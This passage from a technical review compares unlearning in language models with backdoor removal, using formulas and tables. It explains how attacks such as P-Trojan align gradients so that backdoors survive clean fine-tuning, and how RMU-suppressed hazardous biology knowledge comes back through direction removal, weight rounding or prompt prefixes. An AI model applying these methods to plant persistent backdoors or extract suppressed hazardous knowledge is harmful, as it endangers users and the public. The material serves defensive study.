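Neither study retrained on harmless data only, as Siddiqui and colleagues did for unlearning. Min and colleagues' retuning sets always contained at least one poisoned image. Nor did either study test the counterpart of Yoon and colleagues' finding, which would mean fine-tuning a cleaned model on harmless examples that match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger.

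### Where the new weights lie

Min and colleagues explain the return of the backdoor by the position of the cleaned weights relative to the old ones. They use linear mode connectivity, a way of studying the models that lie on a straight line between two sets of weights. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the cleaned one. For each $t$ between 0 and 1, a mixed model has the weights

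$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

Each weight in a mixed model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two original models. Testing models mixed in different proportions shows how performance changes along the line between the originals. The two originals are linearly connected if the error doesn't rise along that line. A rise is called a barrier, and researchers usually take it to mean that the two models are in different valleys of the loss.

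Min and colleagues measured the ASR along this line. For the five published defences, it climbed above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For the model cleaned with the real trigger, it was still 2% or lower at that point and rose only when the backdoored model's share passed 80%. They conclude that ordinary defences stop at the first place where the ASR is low, which is still close to the backdoored model, and that a short retuning can push the model back.

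They describe the backdoored and cleaned models as being in separate valleys with a barrier between them. This is true only for images with the trigger. On those images, the attack success rate is high at one end of the line between the models and low at the other, so the error has to change somewhere in between. On clean images they found almost no barrier, so the two models share a valley for ordinary classification. The useful information is where along the line the backdoor switches off.

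Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, starts with BTI's reconstructed trigger. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model as usual, except that each gradient comes from a point closer to the backdoored model:

$$\tilde W = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W)$$

Here $W$ holds the current weights, $\rho$ is the length of the step back towards the backdoored model, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $W$ the backdoor may already be inactive, so the loss is small and training stops making progress. At $\tilde W$ the backdoor is still partly active, so the gradient still acts to remove it. Applying that gradient to $W$ moves the model further from weights where the backdoor works.

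After retuning, the ASR was 4.6% on the same ResNet-18, compared with 92.1% for BTI alone. Since both methods use reconstructed triggers and clean images, most of the improvement probably comes from the point at which the model's gradients are taken. The published summary somewhat overstates the results. Min and colleagues report an average ASR below 4.5% after retuning on all three datasets and a loss of about two points of normal accuracy. Their table gives 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, with 14.3% for one attack, and normal accuracy there fell from 73.1% to 68.2%.

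Siddiqui and colleagues reached a similar explanation for unlearned images. The straight-line distance between a model's weights and the original ones predicted whether it would resist relearning, as did linear mode connectivity between the two models. They then designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and these resisted relearning much better than methods that work on outputs or hidden states. Researchers in both fields found a relation between the position of the weights and recovery, then deliberately changed the position, which is better evidence of a cause than the relation alone.

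Light retraining is less likely to restore a backdoor when the model's weights are far from any weights at which the backdoor works. With plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If the learning rate is 0.01 and no gradient is longer than 2, then 100 steps can move the weights by at most 2 units, which is too little to reach a working backdoor 5 units away. Longer retraining might reach it, so distance protects against light retraining but does not show that nothing of the backdoor is left.

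Distance alone is not sufficient either. Swapping two hidden neurons in any network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, would move the weights far from the originals, but the network would compute exactly the same function and retain every fact and backdoor. Fine-tuning doesn't normally shuffle neurons, which may be why distance works as a predictor in practice. Min and colleagues' measure is more specific because it captures how far the model has moved along the line on which the backdoor comes back.

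The unlearning methods for language models discussed so far mostly train against the answer or a reading of the hidden states, as PARS does with its probes, and have no term for distance from the old weights. RMU in its original form changes only three layers and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which may partly explain why Deeb and Roger recovered even the fine-tuned birthdays from RMU models. But some RMU models in Song and colleagues' audit barely recovered, so the number of changed layers can't be the only factor.

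### Language-model backdoors that clean training removes

The backdoor results above come from image classifiers. Some backdoors in language models have been easier to remove. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. A single random token in the input made the model give the attacker's label in a classification task. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text for 500 steps removed the backdoor, no matter how long the attacker had trained it. Pre-training these models takes about 400,000 steps.

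Part of the reason could be how the attackers built these backdoors. To keep the models useful for other tasks, Kandpal and colleagues penalised the distance between the backdoored weights and the original ones. If a backdoored model stays close to a clean one, its weights need to move only a short distance to return. This is the same explanation, based on the position of the weights, but here that position helps the defender.

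Other backdoors last longer. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, backdoored Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and then fine-tuned them on clean data, as an unsuspecting user might. When the clean data came from the attacker's target task, sentiment classification, an ordinary trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 70%. After several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks, existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, so the backdoors were weakened but not removed.

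Their own attack, P-Trojan, kept an ASR of 100% in the first of these tests and more than 99% of its effect overall. The attacker chooses the trigger's tokens so that the training signal for the backdoor points in a similar direction to the signal for the ordinary task. A small step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

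where each $g$ is the gradient of the corresponding loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on clean data strengthens the backdoor.

This doesn't fully explain the ordinary trigger. Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary trigger, on a scale from −1 to 1. They describe the 0.20 as a conflict, but it is positive, so by the formula clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor slightly, and instead it weakened the backdoor. The measurement may be the problem, because they compared gradients with respect to the last layer's hidden states, not the weights that training changes, and because the similarity may shift during fine-tuning.

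Yoon and colleagues found a similar relation in unlearning. Questions worded like the forgotten ones produced gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions, and brought back more names. In both cases, data that never mention the fact or the trigger can move the weights in a direction that favours it. An attacker can do this deliberately, and a developer might do it by accident when fine-tuning an unlearned model.

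Kandpal et al. and Cui et al. both measured whether the backdoor survived cleaning. Their results don't show whether a backdoor that has disappeared would come back quickly.

| Study | What the model was meant to lose | How it got in | Tested for return? | Reference model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Facts in a language model | Pre-training, or fine-tuning for the birthdays | Yes | For the birthdays |
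| Yoon and colleagues | Facts in language models | Pre-training, or fine-tuning for TOFU | Yes | Not in the main comparison |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Individual images in a classifier | Original training | Yes | Trained from scratch |
| Min and colleagues | Backdoors in image classifiers | Original training, or fine-tuning | Yes | Never-poisoned |
| Sha and colleagues | Backdoors in image classifiers | Original training | Yes | Never-poisoned |
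| Kandpal and colleagues | Backdoors in language models | Fine-tuning | No | Not applicable |
| Cui and colleagues | Backdoors in language models | Fine-tuning | No | Not applicable |

No study in the table removed a backdoor from a language model and then tried to bring it back alongside a never-poisoned copy. Min and colleagues left language models to future work, and Huang and colleagues did not retrain their cleaned agent. Such a test would retrain both models on the same few triggered examples, too few for the never-poisoned model to learn the backdoor, and track the ASR of each over time. Until someone runs it, the claim that language-model backdoors come back after removal rests on an analogy with image classifiers.

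### Material from fine-tuning and material from pre-training

The table also shows that much of the knowledge that unlearning targets comes from pre-training, while most of the language-model backdoors that researchers study come from a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this difference matters. Two of their methods left little trace of the fine-tuned birthdays but left most of the pretrained facts recoverable. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and recommend testing unlearning on pretrained knowledge. They note, however, that the birthdays were their only fine-tuned dataset.

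If they are right, the same reasoning applies to unlearning and backdoor removal, which are also short rounds of fine-tuning. Unlearning a fact from pre-training makes a superficial change on top of a deep one, and light retraining can undo it. A backdoor added by fine-tuning is itself superficial, so there may be less left to bring back after it is removed. This is consistent with how easily Kandpal and colleagues removed theirs. A comparison between unlearned virology and a cleaned fine-tuned backdoor would then reflect how each got into the model more than any difference between unlearning and backdoor removal.

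The origin of the facts can't be the whole explanation. The models also learned the facts about TOFU's fictitious authors in fine-tuning, yet most of the forgotten answers returned in Song and colleagues' shallow RMU and gradient-difference models, while almost none returned in the deep ones. How strongly the developer applied the unlearning method mattered at least as much as where the facts came from.

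Min and colleagues' experiments roughly test the same question for backdoors. They trained their CIFAR-10 models from scratch on poisoned data, so the backdoor was there from the beginning. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and added the backdoor during ten epochs of fine-tuning. The published defences failed the retuning test in both cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuned models received more poisoned images during retuning (10 to 35 instead of 1 to 10). Still, it suggests that a backdoor can return even if it was added late.

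Gaperon would be a useful language model to test, because its developers planted the language-switching trigger during pre-training. If 500 steps of training on clean text removed that backdoor as easily as the ones Kandpal and colleagues added by fine-tuning, whether a model learned something in pre-training or fine-tuning would matter less than Deeb and Roger suspect. If the backdoor persisted, or disappeared and then returned after training on a handful of triggered examples, defences that seem to work on fine-tuned backdoors would need to be tested again on models poisoned during pre-training.

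## Editing weights, activations or inputs without retraining

Retraining can teach a model something new, so a tester needs a reference model for comparison. One is seldom available for knowledge from pre-training, such as hazardous biology. Smaller interventions avoid most of this problem. Researchers can set some weights to zero, remove one component from the hidden states, add a string to the prompt or round the weights. None of these changes adds facts about Mara Velden, so if the model then answers "Tartu", the answer was probably already in its weights.

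Restoring a behaviour without retraining doesn't prove that the model had kept it. A researcher who searches millions of weights for the ones whose removal improves the answers has in effect trained the model on the data that guided the search. Some interventions can also push any model towards the wanted output, including one that never learned it. Image classifiers are especially prone to this, because tiny changes to a picture can often make them give almost any label.

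### Hazardous knowledge underneath RMU's noise

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge. Using Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the 1,273 biology questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*, they compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), safety training that teaches a model to prefer refusing to answering. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't mask what the model ranked first. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give 25%.

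| Accuracy on the biology questions | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Added prompt prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Selected weights set to zero | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| One direction per layer removed | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

RMU looks like the most thorough of the three methods under the logit lens, but according to the last row it removed nothing. RMU's fixed random direction explains the contradiction. If the noise points the same way for every question, removing that one component leaves almost all of the original state, and the unchanged layers above can use it again. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai had earlier recovered 54.2% by removing a single direction across all layers, so the full recovery needed a separate direction for each layer.

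These directions are averages over many prompts, so they could hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand separate questions. The prefix also contains little information, since Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions. The argument is weaker for the weights set to zero, because they made up 0.9% of the RMU model, or more than 60 million numbers, and were chosen using text from the forget set.

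Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge served as a control. Removing the directions barely changed it for RMU (57.1% before, 57.3% after), so the edit didn't make the model better at multiple-choice questions in general. For NPO, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 45.6%. This damage may have hidden some of the remaining knowledge, though Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's smaller recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning. The lack of a reference model also matters more for NPO, because a score of 45% could partly reflect general biology that any such model would know, whereas the RMU model returned to the original model's level.

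### Rounding the weights

Many people who run language models on small machines store each weight with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, a step called quantisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one that proposed NPO, found that this step can bring forgotten text back. In its simplest form it uses no data at all, only the rule

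$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $w$ is a weight, $N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring permitted values.

They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each while protecting other knowledge by either training on retained text or keeping the model's predictions on that text close to the original's. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the books, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from their figures, places each rounded model on a scale where the rounded retain-only model is 0 and the rounded original is 1.

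| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Return after 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 1 |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent, matched predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 0.86 |
| NPO, retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.73 |
| NPO, matched predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 0.80 |

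In the retain-only row, which is the control, rounding didn't make a model that had never trained on the books any better at reciting them, so the text in the other rows came from the unlearned weights. Zhang and colleagues report that, averaged across the protected methods and both of their datasets (books and news), models kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These averages don't subtract what a retain-only model would score. Subtracting it changes little for three of the methods in the table but removes nearly all of the effect for gradient ascent with retained text. Unprotected gradient ascent stayed at zero, but only because it had also destroyed the model's other abilities.

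The proposed explanation for why rounding to 4 bits can undo unlearning is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Unlearning on common benchmarks uses learning rates of 0.00001 or lower, while ordinary training of large models uses about ten times that or more. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 200, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.6 for 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 14 to 13, both values round to 25 in the 4-bit model, and the change disappears. In the 8-bit model they round to about 14.1 and 12.5, so the change survives. A weight near a rounding boundary can still flip after a tiny change (in the 4-bit model, 12.6 rounds to 25 and 12.4 to 0), so the rounded unlearned model is similar but not identical to the rounded original.

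Zhang and colleagues found further support for the explanation when they unlearned with a higher learning rate and only in the parts of the network that most influenced the forget set. After 4-bit rounding, the four methods then scored between 0 and 16.4, which is about the level of the retain-only model or below. The side effects were uneven. For gradient ascent with retained text, the score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

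An informal, non-peer-reviewed replication on TOFU found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the probability of forgotten answers far above the retain-only level for gradient difference and RMU, and less for SimNPO. Rounding to 8 bits again had little effect.

Rounding a model's weights is a good test of whether unlearning only suppressed a text, because it takes no skill or intent. Someone could recover the text by accident when compressing a downloaded model to fit on a laptop. If the text doesn't come back after rounding, that is weaker evidence that it was removed, since a large change to the weights would survive rounding even if it only hid the text.

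### Copying states into a model that still knows

A test that works through a single layer can show more about where a fact survives. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy hidden states from the unlearned model into the original, which retains the fact and can still decode it from a hidden state. Their Unlearning Depth Score measures how much worse the original model performs when it uses the unlearned model's states.

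Suppose the text is "Mara Velden was born in Tartu". The calculation for this one fact goes as follows.

1. Run the original model on the text and record the probability it gives to "Tartu" at the point where the word is due. Say it is 0.9.
2. Run the retain-only model on the same text, copy its hidden state at one layer and that position into the original, and let the original's later layers finish. Say the probability falls to 0.09. The drop in log-probability is log(0.9/0.09) = 2.30.
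3. Do the same with the unlearned model's state. Say the probability falls only to 0.45, a drop of log(0.9/0.45) = 0.69.
4. Divide the drops. At this layer, 0.69/2.30 = 0.30, so unlearning has gone 30% of the way to the retain-only model.
5. Repeat for every layer, and leave out layers where the retain-only drop is 0.05 or less.

Lee and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0 and 1 and weight it by the retain-only drop. The weights cancel the denominators, which leaves

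$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \min\big(\max(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell,\,0),\ \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}$$

where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ and $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$ are the drops at layer $\ell$ with states from the retain-only and the unlearned model. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is gone to the level of the retain-only model. The direction is the reverse of J-Access, where 1 means intact.

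The original model can supply the answer itself to some extent, because the copied state replaces only the position before the answer and later layers can still retrieve the birthplace from the tokens of Velden's name. As a result, early layers often show no drop at all, and the retain-only run is needed to measure how much the original model can recover on its own.

The depth score was higher for models trained on less of the forget set. In the 1-billion-parameter version, language models trained without 10% and 50% of it scored 0.15 and 0.50. Lee and colleagues also tried to tell 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. Given a random pair with one model from each group, the depth score ranked them correctly 97.1% of the time and the logit lens 92.7%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models represent the same texts, did so 64.8% of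 the time, not far above chance. A depth score of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

By that standard, much published unlearning is shallow. Lee and colleagues chose the best configuration of each of eight methods by forgetting, privacy and usefulness, and six of the eight scored below 0.77. Depth also varied within one model, which was trained to say "I don't know" and scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and biographical details. They suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but has no connection to a particular name, so only the output changes.

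The logit lens can overestimate erasure. After unlearning with IdkDPO, one model no longer answered "historical fiction" when asked about an author's genre. The logit lens put the erasure at 0.80 and showed several middle layers as fully erased, but the depth score was 0.21. The two measures matched exactly at the last layer and differed in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues think the states there had shifted into directions that the output matrix can't decode but the original model's later layers can.

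That reasoning works less well for RMU. The layers above the edited ones can't process RMU's noise, and the original model's upper layers are much the same. Copying a noisy state into the original should therefore cause a large drop, and the fact would be scored as erased even if it were intact beneath the noise, as the biology knowledge was in Zephyr. Because the score is capped at 1, it also can't show damage beyond the retain-only level. However, J-Access agrees with the depth score, and in the audit by Song and colleagues, the RMU models that scored 0.99 recovered none of the forgotten answers after retraining. Those were TOFU models, and the audit didn't test removing the noise direction, so it remains unclear whether a high score means that RMU erased the fact.

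A retain-only model isn't strictly necessary for the score. Across 150 unlearned models, averaging the drops from step 3 gave nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.994). But the average has no fixed scale, so it can be used to compare two models but not to determine whether either has forgotten.

### Dormant backdoors in image classifiers

In backdoor research, the measure most similar to the depth score comes from work on vision models. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tests whether a cleaned classifier still reacts internally to the trigger. It covers two standard image networks across three datasets, seven backdoor attacks and six defences, and also CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text.

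Their backdoor existence coefficient starts by finding the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger. It then measures, layer by layer, how similarly those neurons behave on triggered pictures in two models. Write $S_\ell(X, B)$ for the similarity at layer $\ell$ between model $X$ and the backdoored model $B$. The coefficient is

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S_\ell(\text{cleaned}, B) - S_\ell(\text{clean}, B)}{S_\ell(B, B) - S_\ell(\text{clean}, B)}$$

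where $N$ is the number of layers and "clean" is a never-poisoned model. If the cleaned model has a similarity of 0.9 at some layer and the never-poisoned one 0.5, the layer contributes (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Zhu and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, from never-poisoned to fully backdoored. The formula doesn't enforce this range, since a cleaned model that resembled $B$ less than the never-poisoned one did would score below zero.

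The coefficient stayed high in many cleaned models whose attack success rate had dropped almost to zero. It was highest for FST, a defence that resets the network's last layer, and lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. FST looks like a clear case of suppression, because the network still reacts to the trigger internally and only the step from that reaction to the label has changed.

There are three reasons to be careful with the coefficient. It uses CKA, a similarity measure that Lee and colleagues found nearly useless for telling whether a language model had seen the forget set, though they compared whole hidden states, not only the neurons that react to a trigger. A cleaned model also starts from the backdoored one, so it should resemble that model more than a separately trained clean model does, whether or not the backdoor is still there. Finally, the coefficient doesn't always match other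 tests of what remains. I-BAU scored relatively low, yet classifiers cleaned with it recovered the most backdoor behavior in Min and colleagues' retuning test.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour. They left the cleaned models unchanged and searched for slightly altered versions of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the cleaned models gave the attacker's label for 85% to 98% of these inputs on average, depending on the defence. However, the results of the same search on never-poisoned models weaken this evidence that the backdoors were only dormant.

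| Network and dataset | Never-poisoned | Cleaned | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31.3 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 53.3% | 67.1% | 13.8 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16.4 |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% | 17.6 |

Most of the effect comes from the ordinary fragility of image classifiers. Only the differences in the last column can count as a remnant of the backdoor, and the smallest is for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the setting with the most striking figures. When the search had access only to the model's outputs and not its weights, the difference in that setting shrank to three points. The true remnant could be somewhat larger than these differences, because some of the defences resemble training against altered pictures and should make a network less fragile in general. For CLIP,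 the altered triggers raised the success rate from 26.8% to 80.5% after the stronger of two defences, but the comparison with never-poisoned models covers only the classifiers.

### A backdoor in one direction

Neither the coefficient nor the altered triggers have been applied to a cleaned language model in this work. The nearest evidence from language models comes from backdoors that are still active. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two language models with about 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The payloads were an insult, a refusal and a secret key inserted into code. They took the difference between the average hidden states of triggered and ordinary answers, and found that one direction per layer captured most of the backdoor.

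Their method, NEEDLE, edits the matrices that each layer uses to write to the hidden state, without any training, so that they no longer write along this direction. Average attack success fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Fine-tuning with the known trigger, which Li and colleagues had proposed, left attack success at about 29% on both models.

The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions the model uses for refusing harmful requests. In an experiment with one trigger on Gemma, simply removing the backdoor direction lowered attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14 points. NEEDLE avoids much of this cost. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, $R$ a matrix whose four columns are refusal directions, and $W$ a matrix to be edited. The update is

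$$u = (I - RR^\top)\,b, \qquad W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. Since $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, the new matrix has $b^\top W' = 0$ and writes nothing along the backdoor direction. It writes the same as before along the refusal directions because $R^\top u = 0$. After a further correction for changes that build up from layer to layer, the rate of harmful answers rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

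The formula also implies that the method should struggle when $b$ lies mostly within the refusal directions, because $u$ is then short and dividing by its squared length makes the edit large. The obvious case is a payload that is itself a refusal, for which attack success stayed as high as 15.5% on Qwen. The side effects on safety also varied more than the averages suggest. For one insult backdoor on Qwen, harmful answers fell by 28.5 points, which is welcome but suggests that the edit affected more than the backdoor.

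Kim and colleagues plot triggered and ordinary states and show that they merge after the edit. One axis of the plot is the direction that NEEDLE removes, so the merging largely follows from the edit and gives little evidence about traces in other directions. Their main experiments don't include a never-poisoned model or any retraining.

### Removing the cover and removing the backdoor

| Study | Models | Change | Result | Reference without the training |
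|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Language model | Removed one direction per layer | RMU's forgotten knowledge returned | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language models | Rounded the weights | Forgotten text returned | Retain-only |
| Lee and colleagues | Language models | Copied hidden states into the original model | Most methods left part of the facts | Retain-only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Image classifiers and CLIP | Altered the trigger | Payload returned, partly through general fragility | Never-poisoned, for the classifiers |
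| Kim and colleagues | Language models | Removed one direction per layer | Payload disappeared | None |

In both the RMU and NEEDLE results, a single direction per layer accounts for a large change in behaviour. In the RMU model that direction is the suppression, so removing it restores the knowledge, whereas in NEEDLE it is the backdoor, so removing it stops the payload. Only the RMU experiment shows that a model's internals can stay intact while its output is suppressed. NEEDLE shows that a backdoor can be compact, which is a reason to expect that a defender could remove it.

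The difference may come from what the models had learned. No single direction could hold the many facts of hazardous biology, so a narrow unlearning edit can do little more than block access to them. A backdoor and the fact of Mara Velden's birthplace are each a single link, so a narrow edit might delete either one. The results on TOFU don't yet support this, but the methods tested there didn't target the link itself.

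The same pattern would hold in both fields only if a defence such as clean fine-tuning left the backdoor's direction working and added something that blocks it. FST probably comes close to this in image classifiers. In language models, one could test this by measuring whether the trigger still moves a cleaned model's states along the old backdoor direction, and whether it moves them further than in a never-poisoned model. Kim and colleagues had the directions and several fine-tuned models, but used the directions only to remove active backdoors.

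## Experiments where the thing to be unlearned is a backdoor

So far the two fields have used different models, data and tests, which could explain any difference between unlearning and backdoor removal. Several groups have avoided this problem by running unlearning methods on backdoored models.

### Poisoned examples as the forget set

When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning training data, the poisoned examples are an obvious forget set. If unlearning worked as intended, forgetting them would remove the backdoor.

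Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that practical unlearning methods that had worked in other settings failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. These included indiscriminate attacks, which try to lower a model's accuracy overall rather than plant one particular behaviour. They conclude that the methods offer limited benefit over retraining and that researchers need a wider variety of tests to avoid false confidence.

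Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) used *MUBox*, their test platform with 23 unlearning methods, to try to remove a backdoor from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They had added a 4×4-pixel patch to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Most methods lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and kept normal accuracy. The target ASR was about 10%, the rate for a network retrained without the poisoned images, because a tenth of the test images really belong to class 0.

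Five methods failed to remove the backdoor. L-CODEC made the network assign every input to class 0, which gives 10% accuracy and an ASR near 100%. FCS kept the accuracy but left an ASR of 35%, and MSG, CT and NIU also left the ASR high.

The same platform tested an attack with no trigger, in which the attacker swaps labels between pairs of classes. An unlearning method succeeds if the network stops giving the poisoned images their false labels. The table compares both attacks with an ordinary unlearning task, forgetting 1,000 randomly chosen images. A network retrained without those images classified 90.1% of them correctly, so +9.9 means that the unlearned network still classified all of them correctly.

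| Method | Ordinary images: points above the retrained network | Removed 2,500 swapped labels? | Removed the patch backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | +9.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Unrolling | +9.9 | Yes | Yes |
| SalUn | +8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| ℓ1-sparsity | +9.9 | No | Yes |
| First-order | +9.7 | No | Yes |
| Second-order | +9.9 | No | Yes |
| FCS | +9.8 | Yes | No |
| NIU | +7.5 | Yes | No |

The second-order method removed the backdoor and left test accuracy unchanged at 93.24%. One likely reason is that the poisoned images all contain the same patch, so if the network stops linking the patch to class 0, all 5,000 images are dealt with at once. Images with swapped labels look like any others, so the network has to memorise them more or less one by one. FCS and NIU don't fit this explanation, because they removed the swapped labels but not the backdoor.

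The results also depended on the number of swapped labels. With 5,000 instead of 2,500, the three methods that had failed succeeded, and PGU, another method, no longer preserved the network's accuracy. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei used the settings from each method's original paper, so some failures may come from poor tuning.

The type of poison could therefore explain much of the disagreement with Pawelczyk and colleagues. The choice of test may also contribute, since MUBox judged the cleaned networks only by accuracy and ASR. Min and colleagues used published defences to clean the same kind of network to an ASR of 3% or less, and a few poisoned images then brought the ASR back above 80%. The same could happen to MUBox's networks despite their low ASR.

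### When the defender finds only part of the poison

MUBox assumes that the defender has identified every poisoned image. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* drops this assumption. When an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without the identified examples failed even if the defender had found 80% of the manipulated ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that this happens because the remaining poison plants the trigger again.

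When only part of the poison is known, the retain-only model is still trained on the rest, so it may have the backdoor too. The reference therefore has to be a model trained without any poison.

A method that edits the existing model can do better than retraining here. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a patch-type backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster refined SSD and cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. Every poisoned example uses the same trigger, so the defender needs only a few to identify the weights they all depend on. Twenty questions about one forgotten author are much less useful for finding the weights that store another author. In MUBox's ordinary unlearning task, SSD cut the network's test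 accuracy from 93% to 50%.

An edit that spreads beyond its target is therefore unwelcome in unlearning but welcome in backdoor removal. If forgetting Velden also erased other novelists, the developer would consider it damage, whereas a defender would be glad if removing one trigger also removed others that nobody had found.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, measured how far backdoor removal spreads. They put up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The payloads were continuing in French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and switching to upper or lower case.

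To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text. In 1% of the examples they inserted that backdoor's trigger and kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The other seven triggers did not appear in the training text. This is the overwrite fine-tuning described earlier, applied to plain text.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing "Bob" barely affected it. Most effects ran in both directions. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. They kept working when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other types, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others.

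In a control run, 20 training steps covering about 84 million tokens of the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so the spread isn't ordinary forgetting during further training.

In the Gaperon models, the two language triggers date from pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. Removing one language trigger removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, one of the later six, weakened both language triggers, and removing either language trigger weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing a backdoor can therefore weaken another that entered the model much earlier.

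Removing the backdoors had almost no effect on general benchmarks for most models. The training that planted them lowered scores more. The larger Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.7 to 70.0, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to the additional training, not to the backdoors. The loss matters because they propose that developers plant controlled backdoors during pre-training and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination.

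### The Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compare what each removal changes inside the model. They take texts that end in the trigger of backdoor $b$. For each attention head and feed-forward block $\ell$, they measure how far its output at the last token moves during a removal, as a cosine distance, and average over the texts. Write $\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}$ for the average shift when they remove $b$ itself, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ for the shift when they remove another backdoor $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is then

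$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_\ell \left|\,\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}\right|$$

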